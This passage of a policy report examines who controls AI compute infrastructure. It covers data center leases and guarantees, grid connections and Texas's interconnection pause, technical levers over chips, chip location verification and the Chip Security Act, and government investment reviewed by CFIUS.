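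A landlord has the most bargaining power when a lease expires, because moving hundreds of megawatts of machines is slow and expensive. Extension options reduce that power. Fluidstack's leases with TeraWulf run for ten years, and Fluidstack can extend them twice, by five years each time. *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*, published by Paul, Weiss, a law firm that advised TeraWulf, puts the contracts' value at $6.7 billion over the first ten years and $16 billion with both extensions. The second decade would cost $9.3 billion, 39 percent more than the first, which is about what rent increases of 3 percent a year would produce. TeraWulf can't demand much more than that until the options run out.

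Tenants also need protection from their landlord's lenders. If a landlord doesn't repay a loan secured on the building, the lender can foreclose, which in much of the United States can end leases that rank behind the loan. Large tenants therefore ask for a non-disturbance agreement, in which the lender promises to honor the lease as long as the tenant keeps paying. In return, the tenant agrees to accept the lender, or whoever buys the building, as its new landlord.

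Subleases have a similar weakness, because a subtenant can lose its space when the lease above it ends. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in New York, Fluidstack's lease is below two others. An agreement with the landowner and the two TeraWulf companies in between gives Fluidstack the right to receive notice before either lease ends, to remedy a default by the companies above it, and to keep its space on its existing terms.

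### Why former bitcoin mines became valuable

Bitcoin mining uses a lot of electricity, so many miners already had large grid connections when AI companies began looking for sites. Fortune's *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific gives an AI roadmap* (2025) quotes one observer as saying, "The only place where you can get power and size is the miners."

The miners' buildings matter much less than their grid connections. TeraWulf built new buildings for Fluidstack at Lake Mariner, a former coal plant with two 345-kilovolt transmission lines, and budgeted $8 million to $10 million per megawatt for them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to June 2025 and estimates that the first building was operating within a year, by the end of May 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also cites permits, equipment and completed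 grid studies as reasons a powered site is worth more than empty land.

The table lists leases by companies that began as bitcoin miners or still mine. Capacity is the power available to the servers, without cooling.

| Landlord and site | Tenant | Capacity | Initial term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, several sites | CoreWeave | about 590 MW by early 2027 | – |
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | 378 MW | 10 years |
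| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner | Core42 | 60 MW | – |
| TeraWulf, Justified (Kentucky) | Anthropic | about 401 MW | 20 years |
| Cipher, Barber Lake | Fluidstack | 207 MW | – |
| Hut 8, River Bend (Louisiana) | Fluidstack | 245 MW | 15 years |

Galaxy, another company with a mining business, also planned to work with CoreWeave, according to Fortune.

TeraWulf now earns more from leasing than from bitcoin mining. The Block's *TeraWulf's bitcoin mining revenue falls 69% as HPC leasing surges* (2026) reports that lease revenue rose from $7.2 million to $63 million in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while mining revenue fell from $43.4 million to $13.2 million. TeraWulf still made an operating loss of $88.2 million that quarter. Most of the capacity it has leased isn't earning rent yet, so it needs its tenants to move in as much as they need its power.

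### Core Scientific and CoreWeave

CoreWeave pays for most of the construction at Core Scientific, the former bitcoin miner that hosts its machines. CoreWeave funded $226.2 million, or 81 percent, of the $279.2 million that Core Scientific spent on capital projects in the fourth quarter of 2025. By the time Core Scientific reported those results, it had switched on about 350 of the 590 megawatts it owes CoreWeave.

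In July 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy its landlord, Core Scientific, for about $9 billion. The purchase would have given CoreWeave the buildings and their power contracts and ended its rent payments to Core Scientific. The takeover failed, and Core Scientific remained a separate listed company. CoreWeave can fund most of a building's cost without gaining a vote on who owns it, because the landlord's shareholders decide that.

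CoreWeave still depends on the finances of a landlord that has already been through bankruptcy. If the landlord went bankrupt again, CoreWeave's rights would depend largely on whether a court treated the hosting contracts as real estate leases or service contracts.

### From the landowner to Anthropic at Lake Mariner

At Lake Mariner, at least five companies stand between the land and the work that runs there, and Google stands behind one of them.

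| Company | Its part |
|---|---|
| Somerset Operating Company | Owns the land, about 621 acres, and leases 43.5 of them to a TeraWulf subsidiary |
| Akela Data, another TeraWulf subsidiary | Subleases that land and owns the buildings |
| Fluidstack | Leases the buildings and supplies the space and services to Anthropic |
| AI XPV Platform | Owns the chips, which are Google TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years |
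| Anthropic | Probably the only user of these buildings |
| Google | Guarantees some of Fluidstack's obligations to Akela |

Broadcom set up a vehicle called AI XPV Platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, starting with a $35 billion deal for Anthropic's chips at Fluidstack's sites (Broadcom, 2026). In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) listed Fluidstack as the owner of the compute at Lake Mariner, and Anthropic and G42, an Emirati AI company, as the users. By September, Epoch AI had split the campus into two entries. One lists AI XPV Platform as the owner of Anthropic's chips, and the other, Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* (2026), lists Core42, which is part of G42, as the owner of the rest.

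Google's guarantee applies if Fluidstack stops paying rent or becomes insolvent. Google then has 30 days to check the facts and choose what to do:

- It can pay the overdue rent and take over the lease, which makes it the tenant.
- It can let the lease end and pay a termination fee. This is possible only after the first six years, or if the equipment in the building can draw less than half of a set amount of power.
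- If Fluidstack has missed payments but isn't insolvent, Google can cover the rent for now and choose later.

If Fluidstack collapsed in the first six years with the buildings mostly full, Google would have to become the tenant. It would also have to offer each Fluidstack customer needing at least 200 megawatts continued access to the halls for up to 12 months on commercially reasonable terms. Anthropic probably qualifies. After that, Anthropic would need a new agreement with Google to stay, unless it had other rights. Google designs the chips in the building and competes with Anthropic.

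Anthropic may have other rights. Akela signed similar agreements with other, unnamed providers. Those providers can also cure Fluidstack's defaults and, in some cases, take over its lease. The agreements may protect whoever owns the chips.

If Google paid the termination fee, it would receive a share of Akela equal to the fee divided by the full cost of the development. Google initially guaranteed $1.8 billion for two buildings with just over 200 megawatts, which would cost at least $1.6 billion to $2 billion at TeraWulf's budgeted rates. A fee near $1.8 billion could therefore give Google most of Akela, which owns the buildings. But the maximum fee depends on the date, and TeraWulf left the schedule out of its filing, so Google's share could be much smaller.

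TeraWulf paid Google for the guarantee with warrants to buy its shares for one cent each. Google received warrants for about 41 million shares for the first two buildings. For a third building, it received warrants for 32.5 million more and raised its guarantee to $3.2 billion (TeraWulf 2025). Together, the warrants amount to about 14 percent of TeraWulf and would be worth roughly $800 million at the November 2026 share price of $10.90. They give Google a large interest in TeraWulf's success but not control of the company.

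Broadcom has a similar position on the chips. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom could take over the chip lease or arrange a sale if Anthropic stopped paying. Two suppliers could therefore end up in charge at Lake Mariner, Broadcom of the chips and Google of the halls, which Google could take over if Fluidstack failed.

TeraWulf leases directly to Anthropic at Justified, its Kentucky campus, so the project doesn't depend on Fluidstack's finances. Google still supports the project's debt, according to TeraWulf (2026).

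### Who holds the grid connection

A tenant can take its chips when it leaves, but the company that signed the connection agreement with the utility usually keeps the connection. On the invented campus, that company is the developer, which arranged 200 megawatts before it built anything. If its leases promise the tenant only 150 megawatts, the developer can use the remaining 50 for a third building. A tenant that wants more security can ask to hold the power contract itself, which is more practical in a powered shell than in a shared colocation hall.

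A signed power contract doesn't guarantee delivery. TeraWulf (2026) doubled its contracts with Kentucky Power for another campus, Muskie, to one gigawatt, but the state's Public Service Commission must approve the change, and the second half of the power isn't due until 2029. Once a site is running, a regulated utility generally can't cut off a customer that pays and follows the rules, except under emergency orders to cut power to large users. It can disconnect a customer that doesn't pay, and the state can approve higher rates.

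In ordinary times, a state's main power over a data center is to refuse or delay something the project still needs, such as a building permit, a water or air permit, a tax break or a grid connection. Federal regulators and regional grid operators govern the wholesale electricity system, while states largely oversee retail rates and local distribution (Sofi, 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*). A federal government that wants more data centers therefore can't simply overrule a state's opposition. In mid-2026, less than three months after President Trump declared grid infrastructure essential to national defense, New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers.

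### The Texas pause

Texas went further on August 3, 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission of Texas and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, to audit every data center already in the connection process before letting any more go ahead. ERCOT was considering requests for 474 gigawatts, while the grid's record peak was 91 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). About 90 percent of the requested capacity was for data centers. Many of those projects would never have been built, since developers often apply in several places at once.

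ERCOT postponed its first group study of large projects and said it would not let new data centers or crypto mines switch on until it had checked them. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* describes two sets of checks:

- Projects of 75 megawatts or more that applied for the group study must back up the statements they made to qualify. ERCOT can remove a project whose statements were materially false or whose developer doesn't reply in time.
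- Data centers and mines of 25 megawatts or more that haven't yet switched on must report their power and water use, public subsidies, effects on neighbors and ownership.

Texas's question about ownership covers controlling interests as well as legal title, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The state can therefore require a developer to disclose who owns or controls a project as a condition of connecting it to the grid, even if no other regulator has asked.

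Sites that were already running kept their power. According to the National Law Review article, projects in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid may also be exempt, as may projects that generate all their own power on site and don't connect through ERCOT. El Paso is outside ERCOT, so Meta's campus there may have been exempt from the pause. The Abernathy campus that Fluidstack leases for Anthropic may also have been exempt, because TeraWulf says it is on the neighboring Southwest Power Pool grid.

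Core Scientific's planned site in Hunt County shows that an earlier approval may do little to protect a project from delay. The company had an approved schedule for connecting about 430 megawatts to ERCOT's grid, but a site that hadn't switched on by August would still have had to wait for the audit. In November, Hut 8 (2026) announced that it was buying two Texas sites that already had power and a combined capacity of up to 230 megawatts. Even those sites needed final approvals before they could draw the full amount.

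Developers can lose most of the money they put up for a grid connection if they withdraw. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter the group study, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt campus. Under draft state rules, a developer that withdrew would first pay the utility's costs and then get back only 20 percent of what was left, at most $5 million in this example. Regulators may soften that rule. ERCOT aimed to finish the Texas governor's data center audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

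## Who can technically start, stop, inspect or redirect the machines?

The cloud company usually has the most technical control over AI chips, because its control plane can stop or reassign one customer's machines while the rest keep running. Landlords and electricity suppliers can usually shut off only a whole hall or building. The customer controls its own accounts and often its own encryption keys. The chipmaker writes the low-level software that the chips need, and Nvidia now requires some cloud companies outside the United States to run a program that shows where its chips are.

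### From the power supply to the software license

The table covers a common arrangement in which a cloud company puts its own machines in a landlord's building and rents them to an AI developer. The times are typical and vary between sites.

| Lever | Who normally holds it | What it can do | How fast | Would others notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power controls | The landlord, and the utility outside the site | Cut electricity to a hall or the whole site | Seconds | Yes, at once |
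| Cooling controls | The landlord or cloud company, sometimes with an equipment vendor connected remotely | Let machines heat up until they slow down or shut off | Minutes | Yes, though the cause may be unclear at first |
| Physical access | The landlord's guards and the cloud company's technicians | Inspect, unplug or remove machines | Minutes for one server, weeks for a cluster | Usually, from door records, cameras and alarms |
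| Network links | The cloud company and telecom carriers | Cut the site off, or measure its traffic | Seconds | A cut, yes; measurement, probably not |
| Management processors (small separate computers that work even when a server is off) | The cloud company | Restart a server, turn it off or reinstall its software | Seconds to minutes | The customer sees the outage, but not always the reason |
| Firmware (software built into the hardware) | The chip or server maker writes it and the cloud company installs it | Change how the hardware behaves | Days to weeks across a large site | Yes, if someone compares it with the approved version |
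| Control plane | The cloud company | Start, stop, move or reassign work | Seconds to minutes | The customer notices a stop, but perhaps not other people's work on its idle machines |
| Customer accounts | The AI developer, though the cloud company can suspend them | Start and stop the developer's own jobs | Seconds to minutes | Yes |
| Encryption keys | The AI developer, or the cloud company if it stores them | Open data and models, or keep them closed | Minutes, though data already open may stay open until a restart | Yes, once something fails to open |
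| Software licenses | The software vendor | Allow use, updates and support | Weeks to months, usually at renewal | Yes |

Most of these parties could stop the machines alone, but nearly all must cooperate to run them. On the invented campus, the utility and the developer could cut the power. The cloud company would hold most of the other technical controls, except the AI developer's accounts and keys. The investment company, the bank and the foreign government's fund would hold none.

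Observation is the hardest use of these controls to notice. Cloud companies already record power use, temperature and network traffic to keep their machines running properly. Cruzes describes the power demand of training as high and bursty, because thousands of chips work in step, and that of inference (running a finished model for users) as steady. An operator could probably use the power readings to tell the two apart without reading any of the customer's data.

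In practice, the cloud company decides whether to redirect the machines, but the customer can try to move its work elsewhere. Cruzes rates large data-processing jobs as the easiest to move and training as the hardest, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results. A developer that lost its training cluster could resume training from the last saved copy of its model, but only after finding a similar cluster.

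Outsiders can sometimes reach these controls too. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers, lists cooling systems, building-management software and vendors' remote connections among the weak points. In October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, and the affected stores had to throw away stock. WilmerHale recommends finding out who programs, updates and services the power, cooling and security equipment, and who ultimately owns those vendors. Attacks can also be physical. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain.

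### How a tenant can hide its work from the operator

An administrator with full access to an ordinary server can read its memory, including a customer's AI model. Confidential computing uses hardware features to prevent this. The processor keeps the customer's work in a protected area of memory, encrypts the data that moves in and out, and blocks the operator's software from reading it.

The tenant also needs evidence that these protections are working, because the operator could simply claim that they are. Remote attestation provides it, in the form of a cryptographic report of what a chip is running. Nvidia describes the first three of these steps for its own chips, and the fourth is up to the tenant:

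1. The chip measures its firmware and settings, and signs the results with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia.
2. The machine sends the signed results to Nvidia's verification service.
3. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.
4. The tenant's own system releases the key to its data only after a pass.

Passing an attestation check shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware or settings. It doesn't identify the AI model or its purpose. A similar report from the server's main processor can cover the tenant's software, so tenants can check that the machine is running what they loaded.

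Confidential computing can keep a cloud company from reading a developer's model, but the company can still shut down the servers, disconnect the network or give the machines to someone else. The next customer would not get the model. The cloud company can also still see how much power and network traffic the work uses.

It also makes the tenant more dependent on the chipmaker. A developer that releases its keys only after Nvidia's service returns a pass couldn't start new work while that service was down. Cloud companies also have a harder time checking on their customers. Because of export controls, WilmerHale advises data center operators to investigate who their tenants and cloud customers are and what they use the machines for. An operator that cannot see the work must rely more on what it knows about the customer.

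### How Megaspeed lost its space and its suppliers

Companies can cut off a customer without using any of the software controls. One example is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer. US authorities have been investigating whether it helped smuggle restricted chips to China, which it denies.

In April 2026, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That capacity could run up to about 54,000 H100s, at 1,275 watts of server power each. The landlord redirected the power and space, but the chips presumably still belonged to Megaspeed or whoever financed them.

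In December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after attempts to inspect some shipments failed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts US exports to them.

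Nvidia and the Commerce Department can stop Megaspeed from getting new chips, but its existing chips can keep running wherever it finds space and power. Only the landlord took away capacity Megaspeed had already secured. If Megaspeed had rented machines instead of space, a cloud company with a contractual right to suspend service could have stopped its work within minutes.

Nvidia's power over its customers comes mainly from their need for more chips. It has told neoclouds to limit their Chinese clients to 49 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. After the Commerce Department tightened its rules in November, Nvidia also stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

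### Checking where a chip is

The US government has trouble tracking chips after their first sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a common smuggling route. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has too few resources to track every shipment.

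Location verification would let a chip prove roughly where it is. In the version Grunewald describes, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a signed message that proves its identity. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond and must make a round trip, so each millisecond of reply time allows for at most about 100 kilometers of distance.

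Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip should be in a data center nearby. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server, so it can't be in Shenzhen. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a Malaysian data center with a slow connection. A fast reply can therefore confirm that the chip is in the expected region, while a slow one doesn't prove that it has moved but gives inspectors a reason to visit.

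Nvidia built a similar check into its fleet-monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025), the software estimates a chip's location from the communication delay with servers that Nvidia runs. It can't change a chip's settings, so it gives Nvidia no way to stop or redirect work. In December 2025, Nvidia described it as optional. Nvidia later required it for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all neoclouds outside the United States, so they could verify the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits.

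The software covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time, fewer than half as many as Anthropic rents at Colossus 1. It attests only chips from Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Between 2022 and 2025, the nonprofit C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips along smuggling routes in the region, all older models. A program that the customer installs will mostly help honest companies prove they still have their chips, though it may also expose a company that suddenly can't account for some.

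### What US law required in December 2026

In early December 2026, no US law required chips to report their location. Nvidia made tracking a condition of sale for some customers, and Congress was close to requiring some form of it through the Chip Security Act.

The Chip Security Act has become more flexible since it was introduced in the US Congress in May 2025. The original Senate version would have required the Commerce Department to mandate location verification for advanced chips within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a different version in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department a year and lets it choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic on-site audits would be enough, even if the chip sent no signal.

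Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason. The objection is good, but the Commerce Department could address it when it writes the detailed rules.

The industry objected that tracking might not work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for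 comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for approximate locations. It is weaker evidence of how well tracking would work against a customer determined to hide its chips.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put it in the final bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

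The Commerce Department had already issued an interim rule, on November 16, to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* describes it as a license requirement for sending advanced chips to data centers that serve countries barred from buying them. Unlike the Chip Security Act, which would cover where the chips are, the rule covers who may use them. A separate bill on remote use, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January 2026 but stalled in the Senate.

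### Should anyone be able to disable a chip remotely?

A location check only produces information, but some policymakers and commentators want chips that someone could also switch off remotely. In one version, a chip would work only while it had a valid digital license, and the chipmaker or a government agency would stop renewing the license if the chip went missing. The Chip Security Act, as Eastland describes it, requires only tracking or monitoring. But the House committee's version also directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That study could consider ways to disable chips.

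The security case for a disabling mechanism is that it could still work after a chip has been smuggled, when the US government's existing means of control are no longer useful. A Chinese buyer's landlord, electricity supplier and engineers have no reason to help enforce American export rules. The mechanism would also make smuggled chips worth less to buyers.

Nvidia wrote in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them. It argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and pointed out that its chips are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. The company was responding to both China's internet regulator and American proposals. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that the regulator had accused Nvidia of building kill switches and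 tracking into its chips, particularly the H20, a version made for the Chinese market.

Both Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cite the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The government could obtain the keys to read messages sent by the chip's users. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the design in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

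The comparison is weaker for location checks, which reveal where a chip is but not what it is computing. Security specialists cited by TRT World think these checks can be done without compromising the chip or its user's confidentiality. The comparison fits remote disabling better, because anyone who held or stole the ability to disable chips could stop many data centers at once. Nvidia's opposition is also partly commercial, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can switch off.

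A disabling mechanism would also give its operator some control over chips it neither owns nor paid for. On the invented campus, the bank could take the chips after a default but would struggle to sell them unless the license issuer approved the buyer.

The risk to honest customers depends on what a chip does when it receives no instructions. A chip that stops when its license expires could enforce export rules even after being smuggled, but a long outage at the license issuer could also stop legitimate data centers. A chip that runs until it receives a stop command would avoid that problem, but it could be stopped only if the command reached it.

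## What control do governments gain when they invest in AI compute?

A government that buys shares in an AI developer or a data center company gains a claim on its profits, but usually no control over how the computers are used. Control comes from other rights, such as a board seat, a veto or a promise of computing capacity. Foreign investors who want such rights in an American company may face a national security review, and any resulting terms are usually secret. The US government now also owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

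### Rights that can come with an investment

| Right | What the holder gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | A share of the gains, and sometimes ordinary votes | Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC in Anthropic |
| Information right | Regular reports on finances, and sometimes on technology or customers | The foreign government's fund on the invented campus |
| Board seat | A vote on major decisions and access to confidential papers | MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, at TikTok's US joint venture |
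| Veto | The power to block listed decisions, such as a sale | The investment company on the invented campus |
| Offtake right | A claim on part of a site's capacity | The French AI developer Mistral at a campus in France |
| Golden share | Vetoes for the state, with little or no money invested | The US government at US Steel |

An offtake right comes closest to operational control, because the holder can run its own work on the machines. Investors don't necessarily get this right. MGX is one of the backers of the French campus, but Mistral has priority access to it, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). A government could reserve half of a data center's chips without owning any of the facility, and it would have more use of the machines than a fund that had paid for a third of the building.

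The US government took a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays no dividend, but US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters or shift production abroad, among other things. Three months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had used the share to stop US Steel from winding down work at an Illinois plant.

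### Gulf and Singaporean funds

MGX has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Emirati AI company G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, launched it in 2024, and the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs it, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). But not all of its money comes from Abu Dhabi, since it raised its latest fund from investors in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*.

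| Investor | Investment | Size | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | xAI (January 2026), Anthropic (February and May 2026), OpenAI (March 2026) | Rounds of $20 billion, $30 billion, $65 billion and $122 billion, each with other investors | No special class of shares at Anthropic |
| MGX | Aligned Data Centers (agreed in October 2025) | About $40 billion, with partners | – |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic, xAI | – | No special class of shares at Anthropic |
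| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | – | – |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic (three rounds in under a year) | More than $4.5 billion | No special class of shares |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic (May 2026) | – | No special class of shares |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | GlobalFoundries, a New York chipmaker | About 73 percent | A majority of the shares |

The Abu Dhabi Investment Council also backed Anthropic, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The funds that invested in xAI became SpaceX shareholders when the two companies merged, so they now own a small part of a much larger business.

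None of these funds appears to own much of Anthropic. At the price of Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026, GIC's stake was worth about $15 billion and the whole company around $1.5 trillion (Chong, in *‘IPO and beyond’*), so GIC owned about 1 percent. MGX's paper gain of about $20 billion suggests a stake between 1 and 2 percent.

Voting power at Anthropic is even more unequal than economic ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, none of them reserved for a government. A trust with no financial interest in the company chooses a majority of the directors, and the founders' special share, with just over half the votes, decides most other matters. A fund that owns 1 percent of the company therefore has well under 1 percent of the votes. Each of the seven founders has an economic stake of about 1.3 percent, close to GIC's, according to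 Sloan, in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*.

An investor can still have influence beyond the rights attached to its shares. Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, Semafor reports, and then changed its mind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a 2025 staff memo obtained by WIRED that such investors could gain soft power from the implied promise of future investment. That promise matters less while Anthropic has plenty of cash, but it could matter more when the larger compute payments fall due.

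Mubadala owns 73 percent of GlobalFoundries, and a shareholder with that much can normally choose the board. GlobalFoundries does not make the most advanced AI chips, however. The US government also plans to take a stake in the company, reportedly about 1 percent.

### What the US government reviews

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that examines foreign investments for national security risks. Its powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act. Mondaq's *Observations On The CFIUS Known Investor Program* outlines the two kinds of investment in a US business that CFIUS can review.

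The first is a deal that gives a foreign person control. The committee's regulations set no minimum ownership percentage. They define control as the power to decide important matters, such as selling assets, closing a site or appointing senior managers, whether or not the investor uses that power. That power can come from shares, board seats, contracts or an agreement among several investors to act together. A purely passive stake of 10 percent or less does not count as control, and neither do some ordinary protections for minority investors, such as a veto over the sale of all the company's assets.

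The second is a smaller investment in a business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. The committee can review it if the investor gets any one of these:

- access to technical information that isn't public
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
- a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares

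The foreign government's fund in the invented campus probably falls outside both categories because it receives only financial reports and has no board seat. If the joint venture dealt in critical technology and gave the fund an observer's seat, the committee could review the investment, even if the fund's ownership stake stayed the same.

Most filings are voluntary, but some are mandatory, for example when a foreign government owns at least 49 percent of an investor that is buying at least 25 percent of a business in one of the sensitive categories. An investor that skips a voluntary filing takes a risk, because the committee can review the deal at any later date.

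A full review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. The committee can clear the deal, clear it on conditions or refer it to the president, who normally has 15 days to decide and can block the deal or order a sale. The process can take about 105 days, or longer if the parties withdraw and file again to get more time.

The committee reviews investors, so it would not review a foreign government that only rented the same machines, though export controls might still apply.

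### The purchase of Aligned Data Centers

In October 2025, MGX, BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and a group called the Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Partnership agreed to buy Aligned, a large American data center developer, for an estimated $40 billion. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026) calls the deal one of the largest private equity deals in digital infrastructure, and Varghese reports that the buyers have completed the purchase.

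MGX is a foreign person with close ties to a government, and Aligned is a US business, so the main question is what MGX can decide. The committee could treat MGX as having control if its agreement with the other buyers lets it choose Aligned's managers or block the budget or major leases. The committee would not do so if BlackRock's side makes those decisions and MGX only shares the profits.

The committee's second power may not help much in this case. Its regulations list data centers at the landing points of undersea cables as critical infrastructure, but not data centers in general. Using advanced chips doesn't make a company a maker of critical technology. Unless Aligned falls into a sensitive category for another reason, such as the personal data it holds, a minority stake without control might need no approval, even with a board seat.

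If MGX did have control, it would pose the risks that a landlord poses. Aligned's owners might learn who the tenants are, how much power they draw and how the buildings are guarded, and they would decide who gets space when a lease ends. Conditions on the investment would probably keep MGX's staff out of the data halls and away from customer records.

The deal took about eight months to close, long enough for a full review. But financing and other approvals also took time, so the eight months are weak evidence that the committee reviewed the deal.

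### What a mitigation agreement requires

When the committee thinks it can manage a risk, it negotiates a mitigation agreement, which lets the investment proceed on conditions. These agreements usually combine several measures:

- limits on the investor's access to sites, systems, technology and customer data
- a security officer, and sometimes a director, who must be a US citizen and acceptable to the government
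- an outside monitor or auditor who reports to the government
- a duty to report breaches and changes in ownership
- fines, which can be as large as the value of the transaction

For a data center, the limits on access matter most. An investor could own 40 percent of the company and still be unable to enter the building or see a list of tenants, both of which an engineer with no shares could do.

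The law generally bars the committee from publishing filings or the terms of its agreements, and the companies rarely publish them either. Outsiders can learn a little from the structure of a deal. If an investor has no board seat, or an American subsidiary has its own directors, a mitigation agreement may require it, or the parties may have chosen it out of caution. A company that sells shares to the public may have to mention the agreement as a risk. If a deal closes, the president has not blocked it, but the committee may have imposed conditions or never reviewed it.

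Outsiders learn most about an agreement when the company breaks it. In 2024, the committee announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and for reporting some incidents late. The announcement revealed two of the company's duties under a 2018 agreement that the government had never published in full.

### The fast track for allied investors

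President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and easier access for investors from allied countries. It encourages passive investment from any country, meaning stakes without votes, board seats or inside access to technology. Under the policy, mitigation agreements should consist of concrete steps that a company can finish by a set date, instead of permanent duties. This approach suits a risk such as Chinese-made equipment, which a company can remove once, but it suits data centers less well because an investor's access to the site is a risk for as long as the investment lasts.

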